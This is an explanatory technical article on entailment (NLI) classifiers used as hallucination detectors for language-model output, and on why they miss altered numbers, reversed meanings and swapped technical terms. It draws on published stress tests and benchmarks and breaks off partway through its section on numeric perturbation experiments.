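# Entailment models as hallucination detectors: why they miss changed numbers, reversed meanings and swapped technical terms

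## How an entailment model checks generated text against its source

Natural language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise does neither. Computational linguists set up the task to test how well software handles meaning. It later became useful for checking text from large language models (the systems behind chatbots and automatic summaries), which sometimes write sentences that their source material does not support. For this check, the entailment model takes the source as the premise and the generated sentence, called the claim, as the hypothesis.

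Developers call such unsupported content hallucination, whether or not it is true. The software company Vectara gives an example in the documentation for its detector, *hallucination evaluation model*. If the source gives Berlin as the capital of France, a summary that gives Paris is a hallucination, although Paris is correct. In *NLI to the Rescue*, Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya match the three labels to the field's usual terms. A contradicted claim is an intrinsic hallucination, a neutral claim is an extrinsic hallucination, and an entailed claim is not a hallucination.

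### Three errors and a harmless change

An invented patient record reads, "Metoprolol tartrate 25 mg twice daily was started. The patient has no history of hyperkalaemia." Metoprolol is a heart and blood-pressure drug, and hyperkalaemia is too much potassium in the blood. A language model summarising this record could produce any of the following claims.

| Generated claim | Kind of change | Correct label |
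|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol tartrate 250 mg twice daily was started. | Numeric mismatch | Contradiction |
| The patient has a history of hyperkalaemia. | Logical inversion | Contradiction |
| The patient has no history of hypokalaemia. | Term substitution, wrong | Neutral |
| Lopressor 25 mg twice daily was started. | Term substitution, harmless | Entailment |

A numeric mismatch is a difference in a number, unit, date or quantity. A logical inversion reverses what the source states by adding or dropping a negation, using an opposite word, swapping who did what to whom, or changing a condition. Term substitution replaces one technical term with another, which may or may not change the meaning. Hypokalaemia is a shortage of potassium, so the third claim concerns a condition that isn't in the record. The fourth claim is correct because Lopressor is a brand name for metoprolol tartrate, but recognising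 this requires some pharmacology.

The label for the wrong dose depends on whether we assume that both doses refer to the same prescription. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) discusses a similar pair of sentences, in which a boat sinks in the Pacific and a boat sinks in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the right label is neutral if they may describe two events. This ambiguity matters little for hallucination detection, since contradiction and neutral both mean that the claim lacks support.

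All three errors leave a fluent sentence that differs from a correct one by a few characters, and a person skimming the summary may well miss them too. Such small errors can do serious harm. A clinician who trusts the first claim gives ten times the dose. In a contract, one "not" can turn a duty into a prohibition, and misstating a 30-day notice period as 90 days can lose a case. A financial summary can turn millions into billions or a loss into a profit, or report operating profit as net profit. In a machine manual, the wrong torque or an instruction to open a valve that should stay closed can wreck equipment and injure people nearby. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) also names medicine and law among the fields where invented details make fluent summaries unreliable.

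Researchers can test whether a detector catches such errors by inserting a single known mistake into a correct claim and checking whether the detector flags the result. The detection rate is the share of wrong claims that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags. Meaning-preserving edits, such as the Lopressor sentence, are useful for testing false alarms because they change the wording but should not change the verdict. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

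Most generated statements are correct, as *MiniCheck* (2024) points out, so even a fairly low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than detected errors. Suppose that 20 claims in 1,000 are wrong, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the correct claims. It finds 18 errors and raises 98 false alarms, so a reviewer who checks every flag will usually find nothing wrong.

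### What the models learn from

Most entailment models are trained on large collections of sentence pairs labelled by people. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015, holds 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 online workers read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote three new ones: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions offered "There are animals outdoors" as a true example and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. The workers could use what they knew about the world, so entailment in SNLI does not mean strict logical entailment.

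Four more annotators then judged about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%. The average premise has about 14 words and the average hypothesis about 8. MultiNLI, a later corpus modelled on SNLI, has 433,000 pairs covering several genres of text, according to *Multi-Scales Data Augmentation Approach In Natural Language Inference For Artifacts Mitigation* (2022).

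A pre-trained language encoder, typically RoBERTa or DeBERTa, processes the premise and hypothesis together, and a small output layer turns the result into three probabilities that sum to one. Supervised training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' label more probable. Detectors mostly use the probability of entailment as a support score.

The example of a false caption in SNLI's instructions describes a completely different scene. Nobody asked the workers to change one digit in a dose or one prefix in a diagnosis, which is part of the reason such changes can barely affect the entailment score.

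### From sentence pairs to whole documents

An entailment model trained on 14-word premises does not necessarily work on a news article or a discharge letter. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) describe one earlier study in which off-the-shelf entailment models reached 52% accuracy at spotting inconsistent summaries, barely above guessing, and another in which ranking summaries by entailment score increased the number of errors. They attributed these results to the size of the input. In their example, a model given a whole document and a whole three-sentence summary assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment, although the document did not support the summary's last sentence.

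Their remedy was to cut both texts into sentences. The model scores every source sentence against every claim, which gives a table of entailment probabilities. For each claim the method keeps only the highest value, on the reasoning that one supporting sentence is enough. It then averages these values over all the claims. Laban and colleagues call this version SummaC-ZS, for "zero-shot", because the aggregation needs no training. If the source has sentences $d_1,\dots,d_M$, the output has claims $c_1,\dots,c_N$, and $e(d_i,c_j)$ is the probability that $d_i$ entails $c_j$, the score is

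$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\max_{1\le i\le M}\; e(d_i,c_j)$$

and the output passes if $S$ exceeds a threshold $t$.

In the three-sentence example, the best values for the claims were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The unsupported claim is clear from the third score, but the average is 0.67, which would pass a threshold of 0.5. Using the lowest score instead would make the summary fail. When Laban and colleagues tested this, however, the minimum reached 68.8% balanced accuracy, against 72.1% for the mean. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct outputs that pass, so guessing gives 50%.) Presumably the minimum does worse because a single undeserved low score is enough to fail a correct summary. Someone checking prescriptions might still prefer the minimum, and a system can also show the score of each claim instead of a single verdict.

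Because the maximum keeps only the strongest support, a source sentence that contradicts the claim has no direct effect on the score. When Laban and colleagues added the contradiction probability to the inputs of a trained version of their method, balanced accuracy rose by a point or less with two entailment models and fell slightly with the best one.

How much the splitting helps depends on the model's training data. With a model trained on MultiNLI alone, going from whole texts to single sentences raised the zero-shot method's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset built around contrasting pieces of evidence, the score was 72.1% with or without splitting.

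Splitting the source can also make a correct claim look unsupported, because some claims draw on two sentences at once. "Metoprolol was started in a patient with no history of hyperkalaemia" is a fair summary of the invented record, yet neither of its sentences entails the claim alone. Using larger blocks of source text reduces this problem. For very long sources, Mujahid and colleagues first retrieve the source sentences most similar to each claim and add the neighbouring sentences for context. They score the claim against each snippet, and again take the maximum and then the average.

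Someone also has to choose the threshold. Laban and colleagues tuned it separately for each dataset, using labelled validation examples. A hospital or law firm without its own labelled examples cannot do this and will probably use a default.

### The main detectors

Besides its zero-shot version, SummaC has a trained version, SummaC-Conv, which replaces the maximum with a small trained layer. For each claim, it sorts the scores of all source sentences into 50 bins, and the layer learns to turn this histogram into one number. Laban and colleagues trained the layer on 10,000 summaries, some with artificial errors, and reached 74.4% on their benchmark of six news-summary datasets. They did not change the underlying entailment model, which was trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC.

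AlignScore, from 2023, keeps the maximum and the average but is trained on a wider range of data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes it as a RoBERTa model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification. It splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), so evidence spread over neighbouring sentences usually stays together. Even with the extra training data, a trivial edit can cause a false alarm. When Wang and colleagues removed the comma from "2,000 ft" in a correct claim about the Blue Ridge Mountains, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02.

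MiniCheck (2024) shifted the emphasis to the quality of the training examples. Its main version is a 770-million-parameter model based on Google's Flan-T5. The training set combines 21,000 examples from Adversarial NLI, whose pairs were chosen because earlier models got them wrong, with 14,000 synthetic examples made with GPT-4. In one procedure, GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact in a claim, which support the fact only when combined, and then works them into a document. Without one of the two, the document no longer supports the claim. The other procedure summarises parts of real documents, then deletes source sentences one at a time or pairs a summary sentence with a different part of the document.

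These examples train a model to detect missing evidence, but they may not train it to detect a changed digit, because the synthetic negatives are made by altering or swapping the source while keeping the claim's wording the same. MiniCheck merges the neutral and contradiction labels into "unsupported" and accepts a claim if at least one document supports it with a score above 0.5.

The first version of Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), seems to have been a DeBERTa model. The tags on an earlier release of Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model* list SNLI, MultiNLI, VitaminC and two other datasets, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes NLI training followed by training on summaries. HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version from 2024, builds on Flan-T5 and receives the premise and hypothesis inside a written instruction. Vectara's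 documentation for this version does not name the training data.

HHEM returns a score from 0 to 1. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, a comparison of the company's own models, counts any text that scores 0.5 or below as hallucinated. Some correct claims score close to that threshold. In one of Vectara's published examples for the open version, "I am in United States" scores 0.65 against the source "I am in California".

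None of the four is new in 2026, but they are still in use. Mujahid and colleagues counted SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck among the widely used metrics in 2025. The leading versions are now larger than the originals. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a seven-billion-parameter successor trained on synthetic data from Llama-3.1-405B, ranked first in LLM-AggreFact's undated *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Vectara names the commercial HHEM-2.3 as its latest model and uses it for a public ranking of how often language models hallucinate. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues trace that ranking back to 2023 and cite the limits of current detectors as a reason for their further work.

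The strongest competitors to entailment models are general language models that are given the source and the claim and asked whether the source supports the claim. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a basic judge of this kind competitive with leading detectors on benchmarks where the generator worked from retrieved documents. Such a judge scores claims differently from an entailment classifier, so results for one do not carry over to the other.

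### Entailment without a source

The same classifiers are also used in methods that involve no source document, the best known of which are SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) explains the general scheme. The language model answers the same question several times (ten in the paper's experiments) with some randomness, and a scorer measures how much the answers agree. An entailment model can measure agreement by estimating the probability that two answers do not contradict each other. For semantic entropy, it groups answers that have the same meaning, and the more evenly the answers are spread across groups, the less the answer should be trusted.

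These methods measure a language model's uncertainty, which is useful when there is no source to check against. The score is low when the answers vary and high when they agree, even if they are all wrong. If all ten summaries of the patient record gave the dose as 250 mg, a consistency check would miss the error, because it does not compare the summaries with the record, which gives 25 mg.

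## Why a small change can leave the score almost unchanged

Even when an entailment model compares the summary with the patient record, it can give the 250 mg dose a high score. Some of the proposed causes concern the classifier, which may represent the changed word poorly or may have learned to ignore it. Others concern the pipeline around the classifier, which can lose a correct low score when it combines many scores into one. Retraining the classifier won't fix a detector that loses low scores in averaging, and a better averaging rule helps only if the classifier produces a low score to begin with.

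### How the models represent numbers

A language encoder receives a number as text rather than as a quantity. A tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A number can end up as one piece or several, and two numbers of similar value may split quite differently. Each piece then becomes a vector, called an embedding, but training provides no direct signal that "250" is ten times "25".

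In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a number's value embeddings preserve. They kept the embeddings fixed and trained a small network, called a probe, to use them to pick the largest of five numbers, recover a number's value, or add two numbers. If the probe succeeds on numbers that were absent from its training, the embeddings must contain the information. All the widely used embeddings they tested contained a good deal of it. BERT, the 2018 Google encoder from which RoBERTa and DeBERTa descend, was less exact than most. With integers up to 9,999, its probe found the largest of five similar numbers 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and it also struggled with decimals. Models that read single characters did better. The researchers suspect that BERT's word pieces cause the difference, although BERT also differs from the character-based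 models in other ways.

Studies of larger language models have found similar results. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) probed seven open models with seven to eight billion parameters. A linear probe could estimate a number's size from one model's internal state with a median error of 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. Across the models, these estimates were too noisy to rank two numbers less than about 15% apart, such as 25 and 28. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that the internal distances between numbers mostly follow a logarithmic scale, on which 2 and 4 are far apart while 1,002 and 1,004 almost coincide. Other researchers have argued that the models store each digit separately. The same paper did find digit structure, but this explained only 8–15% of the variation, compared with 55–63%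 for logarithmic size. If entailment encoders compress numbers in the same way, a wrong year should be particularly hard for them to detect, since 2019 and 2021 differ by only about 0.1%.

A tenfold dose error is different, because 25 and 250 are far apart on any of these scales. A detector also doesn't usually need to represent how large a number is. To reject "250 mg" when the source gives "25 mg", it only has to detect that the two strings differ and that the difference matters. Size becomes important when the wording changes too, for example when the source gives 0.5 g and the claim gives 500 mg, or when the claim reads "more than 20 mg".

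Yuchi and colleagues also found that a model's internal states can contain the right information even when its answer is wrong. They asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. A probe trained on the internal states ranked the pairs correctly more than 90% of the time, but the models' answers were right only 50–70% of the time. Two of the models almost always chose the second number, regardless of its value. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task removed about four-fifths of the errors. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

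There is good evidence that encoders represent numbers imprecisely, but much less evidence that this imprecision keeps an entailment score high after a number changes. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Yuchi and colleagues tested an entailment classifier, and a classifier could fail on numbers that its encoder represents accurately.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A classifier trained on labelled sentence pairs learns some patterns that have little to do with meaning. If most hypotheses that reuse the premise's words are labelled "entailment", a model can do well in training by measuring word overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined the 392,702 pairs in MultiNLI's training set. Among the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, they found 2,158 labelled entailment and only 261 labelled something else.

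HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests whether models have learned to judge entailment by word overlap, a shortcut that gives the wrong answer on half of its examples. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. Four classifiers trained on MultiNLI, including one based on BERT that scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set, almost always answered "entailment" on HANS. When the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in this example, the BERT classifier's accuracy was 0%.

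BERT did little better with conditions. Given a sentence of the form "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly rejected the conclusion "The doctor resigned" in 49% of cases, but it never rejected "The lawyer danced". In a machine manual, the same mistake would let "Open the valve" pass as a summary of "If the pressure exceeds 5 bar, open the valve".

BERT seems able to tell subject from object. It had done well on earlier grammatical tests that depend on the distinction, and McCoy and colleagues largely fixed the fault by adding 30,000 training examples built on the same patterns as HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set. The retrained BERT did very well on HANS without losing accuracy on MultiNLI. When they left some patterns out of the added examples, BERT improved on some of those patterns but not others. It still failed completely on one group of passive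 examples where the correct answer was entailment, probably because many passives in the added examples were not entailed, so this kind of retraining can replace one shortcut with another.

HANS demonstrates the shortcut for exchanged roles and dropped conditions, at least in classifiers from 2019. Its evidence is only suggestive for numbers and technical terms, because its misleading hypotheses contain no new words. "Metoprolol tartrate 250 mg twice daily was started" repeats everything in the source sentence except one number. The overlap probably raises the score here too, but HANS cannot show whether it outweighs the effect of the new "250".

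The wording of the hypothesis alone can also reveal the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It chose the right label for 67% of the SNLI test pairs and about 53% of MultiNLI's, while always choosing the most common label would be right about 35% of the time. Workers who had to write a false sentence often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so these words came to signal contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports the same pattern in its training data, where every hypothesis containing "nobody is" had the contradiction label.

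This shortcut should work unevenly for hallucination detection. If a summary wrongly adds a negation, the negation word pushes the score in the right direction. If a summary wrongly drops one, as in "The patient has a history of hyperkalaemia", the claim contains no such word, and its overlap with the source favours acceptance. A correct claim that the patient has no such history may cause a false alarm. However, 133 of the 261 exceptions that McCoy and colleagues counted have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn from them that a dropped negation means contradiction. Experiments are needed to determine which tendency is stronger.

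Gururangan and colleagues found that workers writing true sentences also tended to replace exact numbers with vaguer expressions such as "some" or "at least". In one SNLI example, a woman talking to two men correctly becomes "at least three people". When many training pairs are like this, fewer hypotheses are true only because an exact number matches. A model trained on them may therefore be worse at detecting wrong numbers, though this effect is an inference and not part of the documented finding.

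These patterns come from how people collected the data, and other methods produce fewer of them. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most typical of contradiction were all negations in sentences written by lay annotators, compared with only one of the three in sentences written by experts. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes pairs made automatically from questions and answers about films, in which negation words no longer indicated non-entailment.

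In a further test, *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (Wang, Sun and Xing, 2018) swapped the premise and hypothesis. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so the swap should not affect accuracy on contradictions. But for the six models tested, all older than the BERT-based classifiers, that accuracy fell by 5 to 18 percentage points. One model fell from 86% to 70%, while a version of it with added information about synonyms and opposites fell only from 85% to 80%.

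Shortcuts seem to affect complete detectors as well as the classifiers inside them. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) trained a small network to predict human verdicts on summaries from surface features such as word overlap. The factuality metrics all did best on the summaries that were also easy for this network, and even the better metrics did poorly where surface features didn't help. The hard summaries may also be difficult for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test such as HANS.

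### When source and claim describe different situations

Annotators of SNLI and MultiNLI assumed that both sentences in a pair described the same situation. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd and the second describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators marked the pair as a contradiction. The assumption is harmless when a detector compares a claim with the sentence it came from, but a detector also compares the claim with every other sentence in the source, or with passages from a search engine, which may describe different situations.

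Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called RefNLI in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*. They took claims from two fact-checking datasets, retrieved sentences from Wikipedia, and kept pairs in which the sentence came from the wrong article but a RoBERTa classifier had still predicted entailment or contradiction. They then labelled 1,143 of these pairs by hand. In 905 pairs the sentence was irrelevant to the claim, and in another 135 it was unclear whether the two referred to the same thing. Only 37 were real entailments and 66 real contradictions.

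On this benchmark, a T5 model (from the same family as MiniCheck) trained on five entailment datasets was right only 16% of the time when it labelled a pair "contradiction" and 26% of the time when it labelled one "entailment". Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general language model from 2023 that received eight worked examples, was right 37% and 57% of the time. These figures overstate the error rate in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues chose pairs that had already misled one classifier. But search engines do return passages about the wrong person or the wrong year, and the models often failed to recognise such mismatches in the benchmark.

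Chen and colleagues also tested whether the training data were responsible. They removed the entailment and contradiction pairs whose sentences had few words in common, reasoning that their labels depended most on the same-situation assumption, and retrained the model. The share of irrelevant pairs it identified rose from 54% to 69%, and the share of its contradiction verdicts that were correct rose from 16% to 20%. The assumption therefore accounts for some of the problem, though this rough filter left most of the false contradictions in place. Because the filter keeps the pairs with the most shared words, it could also strengthen the overlap shortcut, which the paper's benchmark does not test.

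None of this explains why a wrong dose would pass when the detector compares it with the right sentence. If anything, the same-situation assumption should help the detector catch the error. The danger is that the detector may find false support elsewhere in the source. In one RefNLI example, the claim was that *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* is exclusively a Japanese television series, and a RoBERTa classifier labelled it as entailed by a sentence about comic books based on the series.

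### Rare technical terms

Photo captions rarely mention hyperkalaemia, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn that hypokalaemia is the opposite condition. The two words also look alike and appear in similar sentences. This could plausibly explain why entailment models miss swapped terms, but the available evidence is indirect.

Most of the evidence shows that detectors do worse when the subject matter changes. The trained version of SummaC scored 73.0% on news summaries with an entailment model trained on MultiNLI, but 62.4% with a model of similar size trained on SNLI. Laban and colleagues attributed this to the difference between news and the image captions in SNLI. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) compared automatic scores with human judgements of corrected claims. The learned metrics, including FactCC (a classifier trained on artificially corrupted summaries),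 agreed with the human judgements considerably less on scientific claims than on general claims from Wikipedia. Mujahid and colleagues found that harmless rewording sharply lowered AlignScore's scores for correct summaries of European human-rights judgments, while its scores for science fiction were more stable.

Legal and scientific texts differ from captions in many ways besides vocabulary. Their sentences are longer and their claims often depend on several passages, so we cannot tell from a drop in accuracy how much the unfamiliar terms contributed. None of these studies tested this directly by varying how often a term appears in the training data while holding everything else constant.

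A model that lacks knowledge of a field should make errors in both directions, rejecting equivalent terms and accepting wrong ones. Without any pharmacology, it cannot reliably match "Lopressor" to metoprolol tartrate. Adjusting the threshold will not help, because a threshold low enough to accept the brand name may also accept a different drug. The model needs either training text from the field or a list of equivalent terms. The swap test is weak evidence that such information helps, since the model with added synonyms and opposites lost the least accuracy, but its vocabulary was general rather than medical.

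### What the pipeline throws away

A detector can also miss an error even when its classifier scores every sentence correctly. This follows from the arithmetic, so no experiment is needed to show it.

Suppose that a discharge summary contains ten claims. Nine are correct and score 0.97, and the tenth, with the wrong dose, scores 0.40. The average is

$$\frac{9\times 0.97+0.40}{10}=0.913,$$

which easily passes a threshold of 0.5. The minimum is 0.40, and a detector that used it would reject the summary. The average would still be 0.873 if the wrong claim scored zero. In fact, nine of the ten claims would have to fall to 0.40 before the average dropped below the threshold.

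The problem grows with the length of the output. If $N-1$ claims score $h$ and one wrong claim scores $x$, the average is

$$h-\frac{h-x}{N},$$

so a single error can lower it by at most $1/N$. In a report with fifty claims, the same wrong dose would reduce the average from 0.97 to about 0.959. No threshold could reliably separate this from the ordinary variation between correct reports.

Using the minimum score also causes more false alarms in longer texts. If the classifier wrongly gives a low score to 5% of correct claims, and these mistakes are independent, a detector that uses the minimum will reject 40% of error-free ten-claim summaries and 92% of error-free fifty-claim reports.

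Before averaging, the detector keeps only each claim's highest score against any source sentence, which can also hide a contradiction elsewhere in the source. A longer version of the patient record might read, "In March, the patient was taking metoprolol tartrate 50 mg twice daily. In June, the dose was reduced to 25 mg twice daily." If a summary written in July gives the current dose as 50 mg, the classifier might score that claim at 0.90 against the March sentence, which mentions that dose, and at 0.02 against the June sentence, which contradicts it. The detector keeps the 0.90, so the outdated dose passes. A rule check that searched the source for "50 mg" would also pass the claim, because the March sentence contains that dose.

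Neither of the classifier's scores is unreasonable. The March sentence supports the dose, and only someone who reads both sentences knows that it is out of date. A larger block of text would give the classifier both sentences at once if they are close together in the record. If they are pages apart, the system needs another way to connect them, such as the dates of the entries.

The maximum is also more likely to be wrong when the source is long. If each unrelated sentence had a 1% chance of receiving a high entailment score by mistake, and these chances were independent, a source of 100 such sentences would falsely support a claim 63% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with a finding by Mujahid and colleagues. They measured how closely each claim resembled the source as a whole and found that detectors scored claims less reliably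 when the claims resembled many parts of the source.

Replacing the maximum is difficult because most sentences in a document have nothing to do with any given claim. When Laban and colleagues averaged over the source sentences, the accuracy of the zero-shot method fell by about nine points, to 62.8%. Rejecting a claim whenever any sentence contradicts it would catch the outdated dose, but RefNLI suggests that it would also produce many false alarms, because classifiers readily find contradictions in irrelevant text. A detector would first have to establish which sentences concern the same patient, drug and date as the claim.

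### Finding out where an error was lost

A developer can tell whether the classifier or the aggregation failed by scoring the wrong claim against only the source sentence it misreports. If the score stays high, the classifier is at fault, and changing the aggregation will not help. In Laban and colleagues' three-sentence example, the classifier worked, but averaging hid the error.

When the classifier is at fault, it may lack the information it needs or fail to use information it has. HANS and the number-comparison experiments both suggest the second explanation, and in both cases additional training on suitable examples removed most of the errors. It is therefore sensible to add training pairs that differ only in a dose, a negation or the order of two names. If the classifier lacks a fact, such as the meaning of a brand name, that fact has to come from text or reference lists that contain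 it.

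## Experiments with altered numbers

In 2018 and 2019, researchers tested how entailment classifiers handle altered numbers. Later, larger experiments used general language models instead, so much of the evidence concerns a different kind of scorer from the one in SummaC or AlignScore.

### Stress tests for entailment classifiers

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined a sample of errors made by a strong classifier trained on MultiNLI. They attributed 29% of these errors to word overlap, 13% to negation words, 5% to opposites and 4% to numbers, a share that is low partly because few MultiNLI sentences involve quantities. They then generated a separate test set, or stress test, for each weakness.

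For the numerical test, they took 2,500 sentences from algebra problems and applied simple rules to create sentence pairs. For example, changing 350 to "less than 750" in "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags" gives an entailed hypothesis. For a contradiction, the rules either changed a number or put "more than" or "less than" in front of an unchanged one. For a neutral pair, they swapped the two sentences of an entailed pair, because someone who has less than 750 pounds may or may not have 350. This produced 7,596 pairs. Three annotators checked 100 of them. At least two agreed with the automatic label in 91 cases, and the annotators found nearly all of the reasoning trivial.

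The six classifiers in the study, all older than BERT, scored between 21% and 31%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The same models scored 64–74% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Naik and colleagues examined the errors that the best and worst models shared. In 78% of these, the models wrongly predicted entailment, the error that makes a detector miss a hallucination. In most of the rest, the models labelled correct hypotheses containing "more than" or "less than" as contradictions, perhaps because MultiNLI's workers often used these phrases to write false sentences.

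The antonym test replaced an adjective or noun with its opposite, so nearly every pair should be a contradiction. The best model was right on 36% of the pairs and the worst on about 4%. Most of the errors were again pairs labelled as entailment. Success depended heavily on whether the words had appeared in the training data. Of the opposites that both models got right, 90% appeared in contradictory training pairs, compared with 57% of those that both got wrong.

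The negation test measures whether extra words distract a model, not whether it catches a claim that reverses its source. The test adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Accuracy fell to 40–52%, and the models chose "neutral" more often, probably because the extra words reduced the overlap between the sentences. If the word "not" had misled them, one would expect a shift towards "contradiction", which didn't happen.

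Transformer models, the family that includes BERT and RoBERTa, did much better. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) ran the same tests on the large versions of three of these models.

| Model | MultiNLI | Numbers | Antonyms | Added negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best older model on each test | 74% | 31% | 36% | 52% |
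| BERT | 86% | 57% | 65% | 57% |
| XLNet | 89% | 64% | 75% | 60% |
| RoBERTa | 90% | 65% | 64% | 59% |

On numbers, XLNet and RoBERTa had almost the same overall score but did well on different classes. XLNet was right on 90% of the entailed pairs and RoBERTa on 89% of the neutral ones, while each scored below 74% on its other two classes. These scores can't be converted into detection rates, because the stress test counts an error when RoBERTa labels a contradiction as neutral, but a hallucination detector would still flag the claim.

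### One changed number in a news story

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) tests classifiers on quantities in more natural text. The benchmark combines the numerical stress test with pairs from news stories, economics headlines on Reddit, earlier entailment competitions and arithmetic problems. Averaged over the five sets, the best of nine published classifiers beat always choosing the most common label by only about six points.

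In a smaller experiment, Ravichander and colleagues changed one number in each of a set of news claims that the source supported. For example, they changed the death toll of a crash from 79 to 80. The classifier was OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, which they had fine-tuned on MultiNLI. It was right on 72% of the original claims, but it gave the expected label, contradiction, to only 51% of the altered ones. They concluded that the model relied on verbal cues instead of reasoning about numbers.

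The result is somewhat better for hallucination detection than it looks, because about 43% of the model's errors on the altered claims were neutral verdicts, which a detector would also flag. Counting them raises the detection rate to about 72%. The false-alarm rate, the share of the original, correct claims that would be flagged, was about 28%. A model that ignored the numbers would have flagged altered and original claims equally often, so this model must have used the numbers to some extent. It still missed more than a quarter of the altered claims, and its false-alarm rate would be far too high for practical use.

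A simple rule-based system that extracts quantities and compares them got 98% of the altered claims right. But its accuracy on the whole set of news pairs was 61%, compared with 72% for GPT, because most of those pairs also require understanding the wording.

### NumPert

In the most detailed recent experiment, *QuanTemp*, V, Anand and colleagues (2024) collected 15,514 claims about quantities or dates from 45 fact-checking organisations and searched the web for evidence. Their best system reached a macro-F1 of only 58.3 out of 100. Macro-F1 averages the scores for the three labels, "true", "false" and "conflicting", so a system can't do well just by predicting the most common one. Entailment models with additional pre-training on numbers beat general ones by up to 12%. Finding the right evidence is a large part of this task, and *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced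 by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) describes a successor dataset that supplies relevant evidence for each claim.

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took 260 true and 604 false claims from QuanTemp, with their evidence, and removed the summaries that revealed the verdict. They then altered the numbers in six ways and checked the results by hand. Three of the alterations have two versions, one that keeps a true claim true and one that makes it false.

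| Alteration | Claim stays true | Claim becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Number in words | "12" becomes "twelve" | Value raised by 10%, then written in words |
| Approximation | "1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1000 dollars" | Value multiplied by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, then rounded |
| Range | "25 percent" becomes "between 20 and 30 percent" | "25 percent" becomes "between 30 and 40 percent" |
| Random number | – | "100,000" becomes "423,823" |
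| Negative number | – | "4%" becomes "-4%" |
| Masked number | – | Hash signs replace the digits |

The main experiments tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model received a claim with its evidence and had to answer "true" or "false". The zero-shot prompt contained only this instruction, and the two-shot prompt added one true and one false example. A third prompt showed one altered claim of each kind with the answer "false", such as a claim that the Eiffel Tower is 351 metres tall when the height in the evidence is 330.

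With the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o-mini rejected 56.8% of the claims whose number was 10% too high and written in words, and GPT-5 rejected 86.4%. Random numbers were easier for most models, and rejection rates ranged from 79% to 97%. The rates were much lower for negative numbers (25–63%) and lowest for masked numbers (11–26%).

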